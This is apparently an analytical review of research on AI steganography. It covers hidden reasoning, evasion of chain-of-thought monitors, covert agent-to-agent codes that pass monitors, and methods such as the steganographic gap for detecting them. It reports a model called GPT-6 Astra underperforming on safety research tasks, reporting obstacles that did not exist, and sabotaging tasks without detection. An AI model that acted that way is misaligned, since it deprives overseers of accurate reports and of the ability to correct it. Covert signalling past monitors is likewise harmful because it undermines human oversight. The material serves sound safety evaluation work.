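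OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the test on seven models of similar ability. They noticed that the encoding instructions also explained the hidden task more fully than the baseline prompt. Adding only this explanation to the baseline raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 percentage points in six of the seven, at least as much as the original improvement.

Two models still did better with the first-letter instructions, by 5.3 points for Qwen3-235B and 3.7 points for GPT-5-nano in a larger repeat of the test. But the first letters of their sentences matched the correct directions less often than guessing would, and answers with more accurate letters were no more likely to be right, so the models had improved without using the code.

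Writing extra text doesn't explain the improvement either. On the longest sequences, Qwen3-235B was right 58.3% of the time with the first-letter instructions, compared with 48.6% when the researchers asked it to write a full answer first without any encoding. The second score is about the same as the improved baseline. The researchers suspect that trying to encode one move per sentence leads the model to work through the moves in order, but they haven't tested this.

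The replication shows that better answers alone don't establish hidden reasoning, because an instruction to hide something can help a model in other ways. It can't show what GPT-4.5 itself was doing.

### From the answer to the chain of thought

Schulz and colleagues switched off the models' chains of thought and hid the calculations in the answers instead. They did this because models have had limited control over how they reason, so a failure in the chain of thought might have shown only that a model couldn't change its reasoning style. It is easier to tell from the answer whether a model can do the hidden calculation.

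This means the results may overstate how well a model can hide reasoning in its chain of thought, because a model that can hide a calculation in its answer may be unable to do the same there. But the chain of thought might also be an easier place to hide things. A model can try approaches in any order there, repeat itself and pursue ideas that fail, so it may have many arbitrary choices like those in the packing puzzle. If the visible problem is easy, the model may not need the chain of thought to solve it. Developers also train models to make good use of their chains of thought, which could make it easier for a model to read its own notes there than in an answer.

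The strength of the training matters too. Schulz and colleagues tested leading models only with prompts, and applied reinforcement learning to small and mid-sized ones. In the packing puzzle, the more capable model succeeded first under both methods. They call their results an estimate of the most that models can learn, but acknowledge that these gaps in testing could make the estimate too low. Still, based on these results, they don't expect hidden reasoning to emerge as readily as messaging did in Mathew and colleagues' training runs.

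They give three possible reasons why nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model: training rarely rewards it, models can't control their chains of thought well enough, or the skill is hard to learn. Their experiments address only the last of these. OpenAI's recent tests suggest that models' lack of control over their chains of thought is becoming a weaker safeguard.

### Reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

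OpenAI tested how well its models could follow instructions to change their own chains of thought. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Following such an instruction is much easier than hiding a calculation, but a model would probably need this kind of control to hide reasoning in its chain of thought.

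OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra also reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its chain of thought contains less of the information a monitor needs to catch misbehaviour. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

The overview stresses that these findings come largely from tests where OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. But in OpenAI's standard evaluations, Astra's reasoning also contained less incriminating information than that of earlier models, according to the system card passages quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decline in monitorability "substantial".

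None of this shows that Astra hides reasoning in unrelated text. OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning and concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that Astra can't yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems, though it is improving.

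The lack of evidence is somewhat reassuring, because it fits the results of controlled experiments by Schulz and colleagues and by Karpov. But successful steganographic reasoning would look like ordinary reasoning, and the overview doesn't explain how OpenAI searched for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment evaluations doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and the same caution seems appropriate here. A stronger test would be to reword the chain of thought and check whether the model does worse. *NEST* cites a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues that tried this on a 175-billion-parameter model and found no sign of hidden reasoning, but that model is far older than Astra.

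OpenAI's conclusion also depends on how much a model can do without writing anything down, which may be increasing. Financial Express reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning, even at the highest reasoning settings. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run text through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation before each token. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Looped models would have less need to hide their reasoning in text. If Schulz and colleagues are right that models struggle to do everything at once, the extra computation might also make hidden reasoning easier to learn.

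For now, missing reasoning is the better-documented problem. As thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI gave Astra similar coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as improving capabilities. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on tasks described as safety research and about 16% on the others. OpenAI's researchers had first noticed the underperformance in real sessions, where Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of those sessions, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors didn't flag it.

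One of the researchers, Marcus Williams, says there is no evidence that this was strategic. The model may have been uneasy about the tasks but unwilling to refuse them. A hidden-message game probably wouldn't predict this behaviour either way, because Astra didn't need to hide a message or a calculation. The agents in the July break-in also showed no sign of trying to alter their chains of thought, so a model can be hard to monitor without trying to disguise its reasoning. The trend seems to be continuing. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

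## Which features a game must keep for its result to transfer

No game can copy every feature of a deployment, and the features it must copy depend on what the developer wants to conclude. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for agents, starts from the principle that a score is valid only for a particular interpretation and use. Hidden-message games have two main uses, warning about a deployment and giving reassurance about it, and these need nearly opposite designs.

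### Alarm and reassurance

A game's result justifies alarm only if artificial help can't explain the agents' success. The game shouldn't give the agents a code or a motive for hiding messages, and the overseer should be the one the developer deploys, with its usual instructions and access. If messages still get through, similar agents in deployment could probably send them too.

A sender's failure to pass a hidden message in a game is reassuring only if a lack of help can't explain it. The sender should get at least as much help, training and text, and at least as many attempts, as it could have in deployment. The overseer should have no more access than it will have in deployment.

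Success with a supplied code and failure without one are both weak evidence about deployment. A sender that was given a code might never have found one on its own, and a sender that failed without one might find one after working with the same partner for a week.

This reasoning assumes that extra help never lowers a score, but it sometimes does. When Tailor and colleagues added decoding instructions, some of them made GPT-5.4-mini fail to recover messages it had previously recovered. A developer looking for reassurance should therefore try several levels of help and use the sender's best result.

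A game designed for reassurance may not reassure the developer, because many current models and agents would win it. Models can hide short messages when they have a code, and agents with suitable tools can build channels that are very hard to detect. If they win, the developer can restrict the deployment, for example by removing a tool or clearing the agents' memory between tasks, and remove the same help from the game.

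The table applies this to the three settings. The last two columns assume that any success came from a game that supplied no code or motive, and that any failure came from a game that gave the sender all the help it could realistically get.

| Setting | Features to keep | Features that may be simplified | A success supports | A failure supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents working together | Memory, feedback, tools, and the real monitor's access to logs | The secret, which can be one of a few known values | Similar agents could pass information past this monitor | Leaks of this size are rare under this monitor |
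| Monitored chain of thought | The chain of thought itself, the usual visible task, and problems the model can't solve without notes | The subject of the hidden problem | This monitor can miss reasoning that the model depends on | The model can't hide calculations this long in this kind of text |
| Untrusted monitoring | The same pair of models, planted faults, and a trusted overseer that checks the monitor's verdicts | The message, which only has to mean "approve this" | The pair can coordinate past the trusted overseer | Signals don't help the pair, though the monitor may approve harmful work without one |

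The visible task matters in the second row because hidden reasoning was much easier in a packing puzzle than in ordinary prose. In every row, the game also needs enough texts without hidden messages to estimate the false-alarm rate realistically.

### An example with two agents

Dineen and colleagues ran a game that keeps most of the features in the first row. A security provider's agent knows which of four network connections is malicious but has instructions to keep this confidential. In each round, it writes a summary of the same public report for a customer's agent, which then chooses a connection to block. Both agents learn whether the choice was right. A monitor reads the report and the summary, and blocks the summary if it seems to disclose the secret or contain a code.

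Pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents were given no code, but after 60 rounds they identified the malicious connection 98.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the monitor approved every final summary. In one game, the sender wrote "the investigation team remains assigned" for one connection and "the assigned team continues investigating" for another.

The researchers then changed some of the conditions, which shows why a game has to keep them:

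- **Memory.** When the receiver read the same summaries without its record of earlier rounds, its accuracy fell to 26.2%. With only the latest eight rounds, it was 95.6%. A game with a single message would have missed the channel entirely.
- **Feedback.** In a simpler version where the sender chose among four prepared sentences, pairs that continued to receive feedback after the eighth round finished about 29 percentage points higher than pairs that didn't.
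- **The timing of a defence.** Paraphrasing the final summaries cut accuracy from 98.8% to 45%. But when a paraphraser rewrote every summary from the first round, three new pairs still reached 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%. Adding a defence only after the agents have settled on a code can make it look better than it is.

The secret, by contrast, could safely be simple, since agents can often coordinate with only a few bits.

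This game gives much better grounds for alarm than one that supplies a code, but two features limit the conclusion. First, the team scored whenever the receiver blocked the right connection, so the game rewarded disclosure even though the instructions prohibited it. That conflict could easily arise in real work, but a developer would have to check whether it does. Second, the monitor judged each summary without seeing the agents' histories. A monitor that logged the summaries, choices and results could probably have learned the code much as the receiver did, especially since the public report never changed.

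*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar compromise. Its agents have to communicate a secret number while a regulator blocks messages that seem to contain numerical information. The prompts set this objective but give no hints about encoding, so success would be evidence that agents can find a code, but not that they would look for one without being given the objective.

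Some senders failed in Dineen and colleagues' game. GPT-5.6 Luna's summaries left the receiver near chance, and the monitor rejected about 90% of Claude Sonnet 5's final summaries. These senders might have succeeded with more help, so neither result is reassuring. A developer who wanted reassurance about Luna could give it a workable code, let it practise with its partner, and fine-tune it if an attacker could fine-tune it too.

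If Luna then failed in all of 300 independent sessions, the developer could be 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions was below about 1%. In a deployment with 10,000 such sessions a month, that rate would still allow up to about 100 leaks a month if Luna attempted one every time. For stronger reassurance, the developer would need more test sessions or evidence that attempts are rare.

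### Measuring hidden information on the real task

A developer can also skip the game and test whether the text in a deployment helps its receiver more than it helps a sentinel, a trusted model that is equally capable but doesn't know the code. Both models attempt an auditing task, once with the suspicious text and once without it. Anwar and colleagues call the difference in how much the text helps them the steganographic gap.

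Let $U_{\text{rec}}(Y \mid X, Z)$ be the best average score that the receiver can achieve when it predicts the correct answer $Y$ from the task description $X$ and the text $Z$. Let $U_{\text{rec}}(Y \mid X)$ be its best score without the text, and define the sentinel's scores in the same way. The text's value to each model is

$$I_{\text{rec}} = U_{\text{rec}}(Y \mid X,Z) - U_{\text{rec}}(Y \mid X),$$

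$$I_{\text{sen}} = U_{\text{sen}}(Y \mid X,Z) - U_{\text{sen}}(Y \mid X),$$

and the steganographic gap is

$$\Delta_{\text{steg}} = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}.$$

Suppose the task is to predict which of two suppliers will win a contract, and both models are right 50% of the time without the agents' messages. With the messages, the receiver is right 90% of the time and the sentinel 60%. The messages therefore raise the receiver's accuracy by 40 percentage points and the sentinel's by 10, a gap of 30 points. Dividing this gap by the receiver's 40-point gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, meaning that three quarters of the receiver's gain is unavailable to the sentinel.

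The gap depends on how useful the hidden information is, not how much there is. A single bit could produce a large gap if it leads a monitor to approve a piece of work, but a long hidden message that affects nothing would produce none. The measure can detect even a perfectly secure code.

### How the gap behaved in experiments

Anwar and colleagues mostly tested the gap on codes they had planted or trained, so they knew what result to expect. In one experiment, they encoded a growing share of the words in a model's reasoning with a simple cipher before showing it to the sentinel. When the sentinel was as capable as the receiver, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. When the sentinel was weaker, the gap was sometimes negative, because the readable reasoning helped the sentinel more than it helped the receiver.

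Another experiment used models trained to track coin flips using codewords. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the sentinel had learned no codewords, 0.29 when it had learned half, and about zero when it was identical to the receiver. Giving a sentinel more time to think also reduced the gap, as it worked out more of the code.

The result can depend heavily on the auditing task. The cipher left digits unchanged, so a sentinel could still use the reasoning to solve maths problems, and the gap on that task stayed near zero. On the same texts, the gap was large when the task was to tell whether the model had mentioned being tested.

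The researchers also planted six codes in summaries of loan applications. Each code signalled to the receiver whether to accept the applicant, through headings, word choice or how the summary presented the facts. The receiver was 27 to 52 percentage points more accurate than the sentinel. But the largest gap was overstated, because the unfamiliar style of the summaries lowered the sentinel's accuracy. When the sentinel rewrote the summaries in its own style before judging them, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which reduced the gap from 52 points to about 35.

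Two of these codes relied on meaning, and the receiver was still at least 95% accurate after even aggressive paraphrasing. A developer who concluded that a text was clean because paraphrasing it made no difference would have missed both.

### What a developer must know to use it

The developer must be able to replay the text, test the models' responses without causing real harm, and see the message's effect within the test. It must also know who the receiver is and have an auditing task with known answers.

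The formula uses each model's best possible score, but an experiment measures only the score each model reaches with the prompts it is given. A poorly prompted sentinel makes innocent text look suspicious, while a hidden message looks harmless if the receiver is poorly prompted or deliberately underperforms.

A suitable sentinel may be hard to find. A copy of the receiver has the same abilities, but if the code comes from their shared weights, the copy can read it too and the gap between them disappears. A different model might be unable to read the code but might also be worse at the task. Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several sentinels, because a gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of a hidden code. This problem is especially serious when a model's monitor is a copy of it.

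A text can carry a hidden message and still show a gap of zero, even with perfect measurements. Suppose a hidden bit means "approve" on even-numbered days and "reject" on odd ones. In deployment, the receiver knows the date and can use the bit. If the developer replays the text without the date, even the receiver can't use the bit, and the gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues also prove that for any finite list of auditing tasks, there is a hidden message that produces no gap on any of them.

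A related test, from *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026), needs no auditing task. It replays an agent's logged prompt with its partner's message reworded and measures how much the agent's actions change. It then repeats this with an outsider, a new copy of the same model without the private instructions and notes. If the original agent reacts more to the rewording than the outsider does, it was probably using a code in the wording. The score is the difference between their reactions, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

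Denamganaï tested this in a simulated market where one seller used the first letter of its messages to signal to another whether to lower its price. The score was 0.59 with the code alone, 0.48 to 0.53 when the messages also stated an intention, and close to zero in the three conditions without a code. A monitor that read only the signaling seller's messages reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets. A second monitor, which read every seller's messages, flagged nine of the ten markets in which nobody had been set up to collude.

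This test shows that an agent acts on a code, whereas a steganographic gap can appear even if the real receiver never uses the information. But a script wrote the first seller's messages, and the second seller had instructions explaining the code, so the experiment doesn't show how the test handles codes that agents invent. The test also misses codes carried by a message's meaning. If a code relied on shared weights, the outsider would react to it too, which would shrink the score.

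### Has anyone checked whether game scores predict deployment?

No published study appears to score the same models both in hidden-message games and in real deployments or close copies of those deployments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), benchmark performance in general doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour.

The closest study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), concerns other kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations and replaced the last response with one from a newer OpenAI model. They used the results to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release, for example by deceiving users about its tools. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the production data, although they had updated their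 method after the model's release.

Across three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test built from prompts that had caused trouble before. This comparison covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods could test.

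Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error was in how often a model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

These results suggest that realistic tests can predict behaviour in deployment, but they can't simply be extended to covert communication. Williams and colleagues used another model to identify misbehaviour in the conversations, and that model would miss a well-hidden message. They also replaced only one response at a time, while agents may need many exchanges to develop a code. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would also probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

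### A study that could settle the dispute

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) defines predictive validity as the correlation between how systems rank on a test and how they rank outside it. To measure this for hidden-message games, researchers would run the same models through several games and then through instrumented copies of real deployments. They should vary whether the games supply a code and whether they supply a motive, to show which features affect how well the games predict rankings in the deployment copies.

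The game should run copies of the deployed agents with the deployment's own tasks, tools, memory and monitor, and nobody should tell the agents to hide anything. In each session, the researchers would give one agent a randomly chosen confidential fact, then check across sessions whether another agent's decisions depended on it. Because the choice is random, a consistent link would show that information had passed between them. The researchers could then distinguish open disclosure from a code by reading the logs and testing whether the link remained when they reworded the messages.

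These copies have to be convincing. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to identify tests, it recognised at least 98.9% of conventional ones and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. They also had a model imitate the responses of software tools in coding sessions. When the model had access to the original session, the code and other records, its imitations passed as real in 49.5% of side-by-side comparisons, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

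Before running the copies, the researchers should publish each model's predicted rank and rate of covert communication. They should compare the ranks with the results using Spearman's correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. With six models, the order could contain at most two swaps between neighbours ($\rho \approx 0.89$) and still pass a conventional two-sided 5% significance test. With 18 models, a correlation of about 0.47 would be enough. Even that many models might not produce a clear answer, since *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that three established agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently.

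The game should also predict covert communication better than a general knowledge exam such as MMLU does. In Motwani and colleagues' main test, models' scores closely tracked their MMLU scores, so a game could appear to predict covert communication when it mostly measures general ability.

If covert communication is rare, most models will score zero and the ranking will mean little. At the hypothetical rate of 0.0013 per occasion used earlier, researchers would need about 7,700 sessions per model to expect ten cases. They could include some sessions where secrecy brings a larger reward. They should report these separately, because they don't show how often agents would communicate covertly in ordinary work.

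If the games ranked the models correctly and did better than the knowledge exam, the case for using them as an early warning would be much stronger. If models that did well with a supplied code rarely communicated covertly in the copies, even when secrecy gave them an advantage, the games would have overstated the risk. If models that failed the games succeeded in the copies after working together for a while, the games would have understated it. If the results differed between settings, a developer could trust the games for some deployments but not others.
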